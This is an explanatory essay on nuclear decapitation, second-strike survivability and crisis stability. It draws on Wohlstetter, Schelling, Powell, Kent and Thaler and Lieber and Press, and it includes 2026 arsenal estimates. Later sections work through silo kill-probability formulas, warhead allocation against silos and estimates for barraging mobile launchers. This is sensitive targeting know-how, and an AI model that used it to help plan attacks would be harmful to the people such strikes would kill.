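# Nuclear decapitation, second-strike forces and crisis stability

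## What a disarming attack is and what must survive it

Nuclear deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making the harm it expects to suffer outweigh the gain. Nine states own nuclear weapons, and all of them rely mainly on the threat of retaliation to do this. An adversary that can destroy the weapons first, or stop anyone from firing them, has much less retaliation to fear. The number of warheads a state owns therefore matters less than the number it could still deliver after the worst attack the other side could make.

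A first strike is the nuclear attack that opens an exchange, and a second strike is the victim's reply. A state has a second-strike capability if it can inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation after absorbing a nuclear attack. A disarming strike is a first strike meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate effectively. The attacker might use counterforce strikes, which target an adversary's nuclear weapons and their supporting systems, such as missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports. Or it might attempt a decapitation strike, which targets the leaders, command posts and communications needed to order retaliation. A serious planner would probably try both at once, since each could make up for some of the other's failures. Decapitation is attractive because it involves few targets. The United States, for example, has hundreds of launchers, but only the president has the authority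 to order their use.

A decapitation strike targets a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, procedures and links through which the state decides on and orders nuclear use. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) takes its list of NC3 functions from the US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The system has to detect an attack and identify its type, adapt war plans, bring the president and advisers into conference, carry the president's orders to the forces, and direct those forces afterwards. It must also satisfy what Hays calls the always/never rule, which requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that nobody can ever use them without that order. Decapitation attacks the "always" requirement, and the obvious remedy of letting more people fire the weapons weakens the "never" requirement.

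A government might launch a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike, for example when it sees the other side arming its bombers and fires within the hour. It might instead launch a preventive attack because it expects the balance of power to worsen, even if it feels safe this year and thinks its rival will need ten years to become far stronger. Preventive motives can build up in calm times, while pre-emptive motives belong to crises and are the concern of crisis stability. A crisis is stable when neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so.

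### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

Deterrence depends on the weapons a country would have left after being attacked. Wohlstetter (1959), who worked at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. In the late 1950s many Western politicians and writers thought that neither superpower would start a war, because both had hydrogen bombs and a war would ruin both. Wohlstetter objected that people were counting the weapons each side had before a war.

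Wohlstetter's best example was the journalist Richard Rovere's argument that a Soviet attack would be madness even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, each would have only about one chance in a million of surviving the attack directed at it. This figure is easy to check. Ten thousand missiles against ten sites is a thousand per site. If the missiles succeed or fail independently, a one-in-a-million survival chance requires each missile to have only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying its target. An attacker with enough missiles and few enough targets can therefore succeed even if the missiles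 are very poor.

A force that can strike back has to get over six hurdles in succession, in his account. It must:

- operate in peacetime, year after year, at a cost the country can bear and without too many false alarms or accidents;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission;
- penetrate active defences, which in 1959 meant fighters and surface-to-air missiles;
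- destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

No weapon of the day did well at all six, and features that helped with one often hurt another. Submarines carrying the new Polaris missile were hard to find and so likely to survive. But Wohlstetter expected all mobile platforms, including these submarines and bombers on airborne patrol, to have "severe problems" receiving the order, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio and destroy the communication centres. Polaris and Minuteman, a new land-based missile, were small, which made them easier to move or disperse but left less room for decoys to get past defences. Scattering weapons widely made them harder to destroy but loosened control over them, which raised the risk of accidents.

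A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and an unprotected squadron might be destroyed by a Soviet missile costing $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated that the cost ratio favoured the attacker by at least ten to one, so buying more bombers and bases could not be the main answer.

Civil defence made a large difference too. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000. With good blast shelters the attacker would need about sixty, and with deep rock shelters possibly more than a thousand. "Unacceptable damage" therefore does not correspond to any fixed number of surviving bombs.

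The real dispute was over how much damage is unacceptable. Wohlstetter called deterrence a matter of comparative risks. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, he argued, so its leaders might accept a smaller loss if the alternative looked worse, for example a revolt spreading through Eastern Europe or an American attack that they thought was coming. The comparison seems weak, because the Soviet Union suffered those losses after Germany invaded it, and no Soviet leader had weighed them beforehand and accepted them. A government that had survived one such catastrophe might well refuse to choose another. His point about worse alternatives is harder to dismiss, because a leader who already expects to be attacked no longer sees peace as an option.

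Wohlstetter thought secure retaliation was achievable, but only with continuing effort. He wrote that guaranteeing great damage to an aggressor was much easier than protecting cities from a full-scale surprise attack. Weapons can be moved, sheltered and launched in ways that cities cannot, and only some of them have to survive. Much of his technical detail is out of date, including his worries about bombers with too little range and rockets that could not be kept fuelled, but his list of hurdles still describes what a retaliating force has to do.

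### Where an attacker can break the chain

A simple model shows how the hurdles combine. Start with the number of warheads a state has ready, and multiply by the fraction that survive the attack, the fraction whose crews receive a valid order, the fraction that reach enemy territory and the fraction that get through the defences:

warheads arriving = N × survive × ordered × reach × penetrate

Suppose, for illustration, that a state with 1,000 warheads is attacked. A fifth of the warheads survive, nine-tenths of those receive the order to launch, nine-tenths of those reach the attacker's territory, and four-fifths of those get through its defenses. About 130 warheads arrive, so the attacker still faces an enormous disaster despite having destroyed most of the force.

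An attacker can reduce the retaliation it faces by targeting the enemy's weapons, command system or missiles in flight. If it relies only on attacking the weapons (counterforce), it needs a near-perfect success rate, because each silo or submarine it misses adds to the retaliation. Missile defences have the same difficulty, but they become more useful after a counterforce strike. A hundred interceptors would make little difference against 1,000 warheads arriving together, but they might matter a great deal against whatever survives such a strike. This is one reason a state can see its rival's missile defences as part of a plan to attack.

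The command system is different because all the weapons depend on it. In the model, if the fraction receiving an order falls to zero, the other fractions no longer matter, and 1,000 intact missiles do no more harm than none. This is the whole case for decapitation, but the attacker has to be sure it will work. It must find the leaders, cut every working route for an order, and know in advance that no surviving officer has both the authority and the means to fire. An attacker who silences most of the command system but misses one working route to a missile submarine may have achieved very little.

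Wohlstetter thought that people took too much comfort from uncertainties like this one, because the defender does not know how or when the attack will come, whereas the attacker can watch the defender's weaknesses at every hurdle and pick its moment. He was right that the two sides' uncertainties differ, but the attacker's are also hard to remove, since nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real enemy. The attacker also has less room for error. Nearly everything in its strike must work, because the defender needs only a remnant of its force to retaliate.

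When both sides have weapons that can destroy the other's but cannot survive an attack themselves, the situation is very dangerous. Wohlstetter compared it to a gun duel in an old western, where a man can reasonably hope to survive only by shooting first. He saw the same fault in Thor and Jupiter, American missiles meant for bases in Europe. They would stand close to the Soviet Union, apparently without blast shelters, and their liquid-oxygen fuel made them slow to launch. They would therefore add little to retaliation but would be quite capable of a surprise first strike, and the Soviet government could easily conclude that this was their purpose. A protected force reduces the danger because its owner can wait. But he thought protection carried its own risk, because the alertness, dispersal and mobility that guard against a deliberate attack also make an accidental war more likely.

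### What the nine nuclear states rely on

States protect their weapons mainly by burying them, moving them or hiding them. A silo is a hardened underground tube holding one missile. It can withstand a near miss, but the enemy knows where it is. A mobile launcher is a large vehicle, usually driven on roads, that carries a missile and relies on the enemy not knowing where it is when the attack comes. Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, but they can take off on warning, and commanders can recall them. An SSBN is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear ballistic missiles and survives by staying hidden at sea.

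The time available to react depends on what the attacker launches and from where. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the target's coast might take 10 to 15 minutes, and a bomber takes hours. Wohlstetter had already noted that, as a result, bombers on the ground inside a warning network looked fairly safe from other bombers, much less safe from ICBMs, and not safe at all from missiles launched from the sea.

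The most useful recent estimates of each state's nuclear arsenal come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. In the table, "stockpile" means all warheads available for military use, except retired ones awaiting dismantlement. "Deployed" means warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces. All figures are approximate.

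| State | Stockpile, January 2026 | Deployed | Main basing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Silo and mobile ICBMs, 13 SSBNs, bombers; many shorter-range weapons |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 silo ICBMs, 14 SSBNs, bombers; some bombs in Europe |
| China | 620 | about 34 | Silo and mobile missiles, 6 SSBNs, a few bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 SSBNs, aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 SSBNs |
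| India | 190 | about 12 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, a young SSBN force |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, possibly cruise missiles on diesel-electric submarines |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles |
| Total | 9,745 | 4,012 | |

People usually quote the stockpile column, but it is the least informative about what would survive an attack. The United Kingdom has about 225 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that only about 40 of them are at sea at any given time, all on one submarine. A surprise attack on the rest of the force in port could leave Britain with only that submarine. The question of whether 40 warheads are enough repeats the old dispute between Rovere and Wohlstetter, although a hidden submarine is far more likely to survive than ten bombers at known airfields.

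China appears to keep the great majority of its warheads in storage, apart from its missiles, even though Kristensen and Korda think it had more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States in January 2026. Pakistan stores all of its warheads this way, and Israel is thought to do the same. This makes an unauthorised or accidental launch much less likely, but a state that gets no warning must take its warheads out of storage and load them onto launchers after the attack. By contrast, states keep roughly 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American.

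All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. Kristensen and Korda give several causes, including ageing equipment and lobbying by companies, but they judge that perhaps the most important is the wish to keep a secure second-strike capability as adversaries improve their offensive and defensive forces. This motive can make the competition harder to slow, because new missiles that one state buys so that enough will survive an attack may look to its rival like missiles for a first strike.

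### The end of New START

Until recently a treaty limited how far the two largest arsenals could go in this direction. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side no more than 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times, in *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), noted that the two arsenals were without any binding cap for the first time in more than fifty years. (The deployed totals in the table exceed 1,550 partly because they include weapons stored at bomber bases and American bombs in Europe. The treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead and did not cover the bombs in Europe.)

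The treaty had been failing for some time. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits, and in September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe them for one more year without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea. He made no firm commitment, however, and wanted any new agreement to include China, which refused. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported in May that Russia still said it would keep to the central limits in the near term.

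The treaty's expiry matters here mainly because it lets both sides load stored warheads back onto existing missiles, which is quicker than building new ones. The United States, for instance, has 400 deployed ICBMs with one warhead each, and about 400 more ICBM warheads in storage. Extra warheads let a side aim more of them at the other's silos. They also make its own silos more valuable targets, because one incoming warhead could then destroy several. The expiry does not by itself make a disarming strike feasible. The treaty's data exchanges have also ended, so outside analysts now have to estimate what the two governments used to declare.

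Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September 2026, when Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said negotiations would take a long time in any case (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

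## Why fear of being struck first can start a war

A government that wants no war may still start one because it thinks its rival is about to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic analysis of this problem, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), while the superpowers were building their first long-range missiles. He asked whether two rational governments could reason their way into a war that neither had any other motive to fight.

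In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or the householder may think that the burglar thinks so, and so on. Each then has a reason to fire in self-defence, which strengthens the other's reason to fire. Two nuclear states can end up in the same position if the side that attacks first fares better than the side that attacks second, even when both would much prefer peace.

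### How sure a government has to be

Suppose a government in a crisis can either strike now or wait. Striking first costs it F, which is mostly the retaliation it will suffer. Waiting costs nothing if the rival also waits, and S if the rival strikes. Let p be the government's estimate of the chance that the rival will strike. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × S, so striking is the cheaper choice when

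p × S > F, or p > F/S

If F is at least as large as S, no amount of fear makes striking worthwhile. Otherwise, the government strikes once its estimate of the chance of being attacked exceeds the threshold F/S.

Suppose a government would suffer 100 units of damage if it were struck first, and 90 from retaliation if it struck first itself. Striking first reduces the damage by only a tenth, so the government should do it only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If it could carry out a decapitation strike with a 50 per cent chance of preventing retaliation, the expected damage from striking first would fall to 45 units and the threshold to 45 per cent. The government could then strike first even if it thought an attack was less likely than not. It would still expect almost half the damage of the worst case, so it could decide to strike without believing that it would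 gain anything from the war.

Schelling gives a more general rule, which compares the losses from two mistakes. A government that strikes when its rival would have waited loses F, and one that waits when its rival strikes loses S − F more than if it had struck first. A government should hold back as long as the odds of an attack are lower than the ratio of F to S − F. This ratio is 90 to 10 without the decapitation strike and 45 to 55 with it, which gives the same two thresholds.

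The calculation is a simplification that treats the decision as happening once, with no chance to wait an hour and reassess. It assigns the same loss to a first strike whether or not the rival's missiles are already on their way. F includes only retaliation and leaves out fallout, the reaction of other states and any reluctance to kill millions of people, all of which would raise the threshold. The calculation also assumes that a leader cares only about the average outcome, although many would refuse to risk their country on even odds.

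The assumption that neither side loses anything by waiting errs in the other direction. Wohlstetter pointed out that a government may expect to suffer even if nobody fires. If its loss from mutual waiting is W, the threshold becomes (F − W)/(S − W). When W is 20, the threshold falls from 0.45 to about 0.31. The 50 per cent figure is also invented, and the real odds of disarming a rival depend on its silos, launchers, bombers, submarines and command system.

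### How one side's threshold raises the other side's fear

A new weapon that lowers one government's threshold for striking first also gives its rival more to fear. Suppose each of two governments treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for the other's estimate of the chance of being attacked. If both have thresholds of 0.90, each sees a 0.10 chance that the other is frightened enough to strike, and both wait. If the first government acquires the decapitation weapon, its threshold drops to 0.45, and the second government's estimate of the chance of an attack rises from 0.10 to 0.55, although nobody's intentions have changed. The second government still waits, because its own threshold is 0.90. But if it acquires the same weapon, both thresholds are 0.45, both estimates are 0.55, and each government has a reason to strike immediately. The assumption about beliefs is arbitrary,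 but any similar one would move the estimates in the same direction.

The weaker side can also have a motive to strike first. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, a 2015 draft by the political scientists Kroenig and Trager, describes a state that could lose most of its weapons to a first strike. That state badly wants to avoid nuclear war, but if it expects one anyway, it would rather launch before its weapons are destroyed. The stronger state can work this out, which gives it another reason to strike quickly.

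Schelling's conclusion was less alarming than the burglar story suggests. In his basic model, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both know these chances. He assumes that they will choose peace whenever it is the best outcome for both. If each has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, the value of peace falls from 1 to 0.64, but neither decides to attack. If one player's chance is 80 per cent, the other strikes in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, strikes too. The threshold for attacking is 50 per cent. In this model, fear therefore either changes nobody's decision or makes war certain, and it never turns a small danger into a moderate one. The chain of "he thinks that I think" adds nothing, because both players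 can see the basic dangers and calculate what follows.

The two governments with decapitation weapons were in danger because neither could see the other's estimate. Schelling identified other ways that fear can reinforce itself. Two nervous people with guns are each more likely to fire as they become more frightened, whatever they would decide on reflection. If the members of a committee have different thresholds for attacking, more of them will vote to attack as the danger rises. For nuclear forces, the most important case is an imperfect warning system, because it can trap even calm, rational governments in this cycle.

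A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. With given equipment, a government can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. When an attack seems more likely, it is sensible for a government to require less evidence before responding, but this also makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm. Its rival sees this added danger and requires less evidence too. Both are then less safe, even though each has responded sensibly to the other. In the symmetrical version of Schelling's model, where both sides value peace more than a successful surprise attack and must have identical warning systems, both would be better off with no warning system.

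An agreement to require stronger evidence of an attack before launching would help both sides, but it would be hard to enforce because inspectors cannot see what standard a leader will apply in an emergency. Schelling therefore preferred changes to equipment such as radar, which inspectors can examine, and suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system.

He also showed that a state can gain by giving up its ability to attack by surprise. Suppose that in the basic model one player has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and the other a 20 per cent chance. The steadier player expects 0.20 from striking first and 0.12 from mutual restraint, so it prefers to strike. The other player knows this and strikes as well, and both get 0. If the steadier player could not attack by surprise, it would wait, and both would do better than 0. A treaty can remove weapons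 for this reason. In the late-1980s essay *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, the political scientist Hermann credits the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles with helping crisis stability. The treaty eliminated the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system with little or no warning.

### Kent and Thaler's index

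In *First-Strike Stability* (1989), RAND analysts Glenn Kent and David Thaler set out a method for expressing the comparison between striking first and striking second as a single number. They defined first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the existing nuclear forces give the other a motive to strike first.

The method works out a nuclear exchange on paper twice, once with each side attacking first. The analyst estimates how many warheads would survive and arrive in each case and converts the damage into costs. A side's cost rises with the damage it suffers, and also with its failure to damage what the other side values. The cost of going first divided by the cost of going second is the same F/S as before, and the index multiplies the two sides' ratios:

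index = (F/S for the United States) × (F/S for the Soviet Union)

An index near 1 means neither side would do much better by going first. In the earlier example, two ordinary forces give an index of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The index falls to about 0.41 if one side gets the decapitation weapon and to about 0.20 if both do.

In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, an earlier version of the work, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found no undue instability in the forces of the time. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and the way states base them matter more. Suppose two sides have 2,000 warheads each, and a quarter of either side's warheads would survive an attack. If both halve their forces and the same fraction survives, the retaliation falls from 500 warheads to 250, so F falls. S may hardly change, since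 a first strike with 1,000 warheads is about as ruinous as one with 2,000. Kent and colleagues therefore wanted any reductions to come with better basing.

In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) then added nationwide missile defences to the calculation. They judged that stability was robust, but that such defences would generally erode it if either superpower deployed them to compete with the other's missiles. Interceptors work best against retaliation already weakened by a first strike, so they reduce F more than S.

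The largest omission from the index is p. The two ratios indicate how frightened each government would have to be before striking, but not how frightened it is likely to become. The same forces therefore have the same index in calm periods and at the worst point of a crisis. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989), also written at RAND, modelled how leaders might reason their way to a first strike. Such models are harder to check than calculations about warheads, but they address the part of the problem that the index leaves out.

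Multiplying the ratios also hides differences between the two sides. An index of 0.41 could describe a nearly secure state facing one that is strongly tempted to strike, or two moderately tempted states. The index also depends on how much the analyst assumes a leader values hurting the enemy.

These calculations also usually leave out the command system. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, says that models in the field, including his own earlier ones, normally count only attacks on the weapons. He thinks real war plans probably concentrate heavily on command and control, because even delaying the launch order may give other warheads enough time to destroy the missiles. If so, an index based only on surviving warheads may overstate the safety of a state with well-protected missiles but a fragile command system.

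### Powell's objection

In the threshold model a government has only two choices, but in most crises it can also back down. The political scientist Robert Powell thought the usual account of crisis stability focused too much on the advantage of striking first. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), he studied a set of games in which that advantage exists but nobody ever strikes. He identified four general conditions that together guarantee this result, and concluded that a first-strike advantage is only one of several things that interact to make a crisis dangerous.

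Adding a third option to the earlier example shows why being able to back down matters. Suppose a government can concede the dispute, which ends the danger. The government with the decapitation weapon then loses 45 if it strikes, an expected 100 × p if it waits, and 20 if it concedes. It should wait if p is below 0.20 and concede if p is higher. Striking is never the best choice, so the threshold of 0.45 has no effect. If the rival has the same options, it will not strike either, and once both governments understand this, they have much less to fear. The first-strike advantage could tempt a state only if it preferred nuclear war to losing the dispute.

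*Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009), a book chapter from 1990, extended the analysis to more than two nuclear powers. With M powers, the crisis is completely stable if the threshold for a first strike is above (M − 1)/M. One way to understand the fraction is that only one state can strike first. If three states share the same beliefs, their estimates of the chance that another state will strike first can average no more than two-thirds. When the threshold is higher than that, at least one state cannot be frightened enough to strike. The other two can then rule out an attack by that state and apply the same reasoning to each other. For three powers, a threshold of 0.90 therefore guarantees stability. A threshold of 0.45 does not, although this does not make war likely.

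Powell's logic seems right, and it is a good answer to anyone who infers danger directly from a count of missiles and silos. But it is reassuring only to the extent that conceding ends the danger. Suppose the government thinks there is a chance q that its rival will attack even after a concession. The expected loss from conceding is then 20 + 100 × q. If the loss from striking first is 90, conceding is better as long as q is below 0.70. The decapitation weapon reduces the loss from striking first to 45, so conceding is better only if q is below 0.25. A government with the weapon must therefore trust its rival more before it will back down.

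Misperception can destroy that trust. Hermann describes how two governments that feel secure at the start of a crisis might lose that confidence. They may discover weaknesses, such as important units being away for maintenance. Each puts its forces on alert as a precaution and sees the other's alert as preparation for an attack. Tired and frightened officials may start to treat the worst possibility as the most probable one. Leaders may then believe that their own forces would not survive an attack and that war is almost inevitable, and they may suspect that the other side has reached the same conclusions.

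Press adds that the steps a vulnerable state takes to protect itself, such as dispersing its missiles or switching on emergency communications, can look like the last steps before a launch. These are mistakes about the other side's intentions, and they remain possible even if two well-informed governments would not make them.

More directly, time pressure makes it harder to back down, because a government needs time to agree on a concession, and its rival then needs time to receive it, believe it and call off its forces. If leaders think missiles will arrive in 15 minutes, they may in practice have only the two choices in the original model. Hermann accepts that a crisis can improve decisions at first, because the best people drop their other work and senior officials can override the bureaucracy, but he expects this advantage to fade as people tire.

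Powell's stable games also require that war starts only if somebody decides to start it. Schelling doubted that governments have this much control, because subordinates act on delegated authority, decisions depend on who happens to be in the room, and warnings are ambiguous. He described the brink of war as a curved slope of uncertain steepness, on which people may slip despite their best efforts. States can exploit this risk. A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose over a limited dispute is hard to believe, but a state can credibly do things that make an unintended war somewhat more likely, and leave its opponent to end the danger by giving way.

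Schelling's purest example was a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off total war if the wrong number comes up. A risk that sounds tolerable at 1 per cent a week adds up to nearly 10 per cent over ten weeks. Each side may also hold out, hoping the other will back down first. War can then break out even if neither side wants it or misjudges the other's aims.

### Secure retaliation and smaller wars

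Secure second-strike forces help by keeping F high, but they may also make both sides readier to fight a limited war if both feel sure it will stay limited. Analysts call this the stability-instability paradox. Kroenig and Trager trace the idea to the British strategist Liddell Hart in 1956, and it later became associated with the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. During the Cold War, some American strategists worried that stable nuclear forces would free the Soviet Union to invade Western Europe. They wanted to preserve some instability, in the form of a risk that a conventional war there would become nuclear.

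In Kroenig and Trager's model of the paradox, two states first learn how costly a conventional war would be for each. Either may then start one, and if one does, both must decide at the same moment whether to launch a nuclear first strike. If either state could gain a large advantage by striking first, both can see that any conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. This restraint disappears when both have secure forces, and a sufficiently dissatisfied state may attack.

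In the model, nuclear war comes from a deliberate choice. If it can instead start by accident, and the risk rises as the fighting gets worse, the conclusion can reverse, as Kroenig and Trager acknowledge. A weak state may then attack because it expects its stronger enemy to hold back for fear of a nuclear accident. In a later paper, Powell treats this as a trade-off between power and risk, in which bringing more force to a dispute improves a state's chances but makes escalation more likely. India and Pakistan fought a limited war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and scholars still disagree over whether the weapons encouraged it.

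Kroenig and Trager also tested the paradox on every pair of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992. The pairs had 46 militarised disputes, a category that runs from threats of force to open war. Disputes were about ten times as likely under a stable nuclear balance as under an unstable one, a 950 per cent increase in probability.

This effect is very large, but there are reasons for caution. Kroenig and Trager's main measure counts a pair as stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. This captures the weapons' reach much better than their ability to survive an attack, so two small, exposed arsenals could count as stable. States also tend to build missiles that can reach the countries they quarrel with, so the quarrels may explain the missiles. Kroenig and Trager controlled for other influences and found no sign that this selection drove the result, but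 46 disputes is a small sample for separating selection from a real effect.

If the estimate were right, secure forces would lower the overall risk of nuclear war only if they cut the chance of any one dispute turning nuclear by more than about 90 percent. They may well do so, but none of the 46 disputes ended in nuclear war, so there is no observed rate to compare.

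## What it takes to destroy silos, mobile launchers and bombers

The temptation to strike first depends largely on how much of the rival's force the strike would destroy. An outsider can estimate this for missile silos with a short formula, because silos don't move and engineers know roughly how much blast they can withstand. The estimate is harder for mobile launchers because the attacker has to find them first.

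### The odds against a silo

The formula needs two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is how close a warhead must explode to destroy the silo, and it depends on the warhead's yield and the silo's strength. The circular error probable (CEP) measures accuracy: half of all warheads land within this distance of the point they were aimed at. If the misses scatter evenly around the silo, a warhead that arrives and explodes has this chance of destroying it:

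P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If the lethal radius is 200 metres and the CEP is 100 metres, the ratio is 2, its square is 4, and P is 1 − 0.0625, or about 0.94. If only 90 per cent of warheads work, the chance of destroying the silo falls to 0.84. Two warheads that succeed or fail independently will both fail about 2.4 per cent of the time, so the chance that at least one destroys the silo is about 0.976.

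An attacker using 200 such warheads against 100 silos would leave an average of 2.4 missiles intact. Each missile has a 0.976 chance of being destroyed, so the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.976 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 8 per cent. Adding a third warhead for each silo would raise that chance to about 68 per cent, but would require 100 more warheads.

Accuracy matters much more than explosive power in this calculation. Lethal radius grows only with the cube root of yield, so doubling it requires a warhead eight times as powerful. Halving the CEP raises the chance of destroying the target by the same amount.

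The result also depends on the warheads failing independently, and several things could make them fail together. Many missiles carry more than one warhead, and if both warheads aimed at each silo are on the same missile, a single engine failure loses both. The average number of surviving silos then rises from 2.4 to about 10. Planners can avoid this by taking the two warheads from different missiles. Fratricide, in which debris from the first explosion destroys the second warhead on its way in, is harder to avoid.

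An error in the planners' assumptions would affect every warhead at once, and the attacker might not discover it until after the strike. If the silos are stronger than assumed and the true lethal radius is 140 metres, about 11 of the 100 would survive.

### Lieber and Press's case for a disarming strike

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2006) began a long dispute by arguing, in *The End of MAD?*, that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy" and could conceivably disarm the long-range forces of both Russia and China. American weapons had steadily improved, Russia's force had decayed since the Cold War, and China was modernising very slowly. Lieber and Press reached their conclusion using a simple model of a nuclear exchange, which tested whether mutual assured destruction (MAD) still held, that is, whether each side could still destroy the other after being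 attacked.

In a shorter version for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, they described a surprise attack with a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and ICBM. They wrote that the result held if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than they assumed, or only 70 per cent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder. These checks resolve some of the doubts about the formula, but they change one assumption at a time, and a real attack could go wrong in several ways at once.

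Lieber and Press later extended the argument from the American arsenal to technology in general. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) argued that better accuracy and better sensors were making it harder for any state to protect its weapons by hardening or hiding them. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. Leaving reliability aside, the formula implies that such an increase requires the ratio of lethal radius to CEP to rise about fivefold. An attacker who relied on yield alone would need a warhead roughly 120 times as powerful.

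The brief concludes that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 hardened silos, but this depends heavily on the success rate assumed for each warhead. Inside Science, a news service that reported on the same research, gave the modern rate as 80 per cent. If two warheads are aimed at each silo and succeed or fail independently, a 90 per cent rate leaves an average of two of the 200 silos intact and gives a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. An 80 per cent rate leaves an average of eight and lowers that chance to about 1 in 3,500. Either result would be a remarkable military success but would probably still leave the attacker facing retaliation.

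An attacker can improve these odds if it can see which of its missiles have failed and quickly send replacements. Glaser and Fetter (2016) considered this option in examining whether the United States could still limit the damage from a Chinese attack. China then had about 20 silo-based missiles able to reach the United States. If American intelligence had found all the silos, Glaser and Fetter put the chance that no missile would survive at 55 to 95 per cent. Rapidly replacing failed missiles raised it to at least 90 per cent. The attack would need only 10 submarine-launched missiles or 40 land-based ones, a small part of the American force.

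So Lieber and Press were right about small numbers of silos at known locations. But Glaser and Fetter thought the United States was losing its ability to disarm China, because China was putting more of its missiles on trucks.

### Finding a mobile launcher and losing it again

A mobile launcher is safest when it has left its base with a nuclear warhead on board. In 2016 China reportedly kept its launchers in garrison during peacetime and stored the warheads elsewhere. To ready the force, crews would have to move the warheads by special train and road convoy, fit them to the missiles and drive the launchers out. American intelligence might recognise these movements. An attacker could then hit the garrisons and storage sites, or destroy the tunnels and bridges between them.

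For this reason the same force can be very vulnerable one day and hard to destroy a few days later. Glaser and Fetter cite RAND estimates that 15 to 27 Chinese warheads would have survived an American strike in 2017 if China's forces were at low alert, and 41 to 72 if they were at high alert. Modernisation had raised these figures from 6 and 15 in 2003, but going on alert still more than doubled the number of survivors. Going on alert can also look like preparation for an attack, as Hermann and Press warned, and an attacker who fears losing its chance has a reason to strike before the launchers leave.

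Once a launcher is in the field, the attacker must find it and then hit it before it moves too far. Glaser and Fetter judged that the United States could easily destroy a launcher that stayed still for more than half an hour after being located. If it was driving down a highway, the attacker could barrage the road ahead with a few to a dozen warheads. Destroying China's 25 mobile missiles of that type would therefore take about 25 weapons if they were parked and 100 to 300 if they were moving.

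A mobile launcher takes far fewer warheads to destroy if it has to stay on roads. As a rough example, suppose a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour and the warheads arrive 30 minutes after the last sighting. It could be anywhere along the next 20 kilometres of road, and if each explosion destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, four warheads cover that stretch. If the launcher can drive across open country in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres, and the attacker needs at least 45 warheads. Any delay in processing an image or choosing a target gives the launcher more time to move and makes the search area larger.

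The best-known practical test of finding and destroying mobile launchers came in the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft flew about 1,000 sorties over six weeks in search of Iraq's 30 or so mobile Scud launchers. The United States controlled the air, but nobody confirmed the destruction of any launcher, and Iraq fired 88 missiles. Iraqi crews set up quickly, avoided using their radios and put out decoys.

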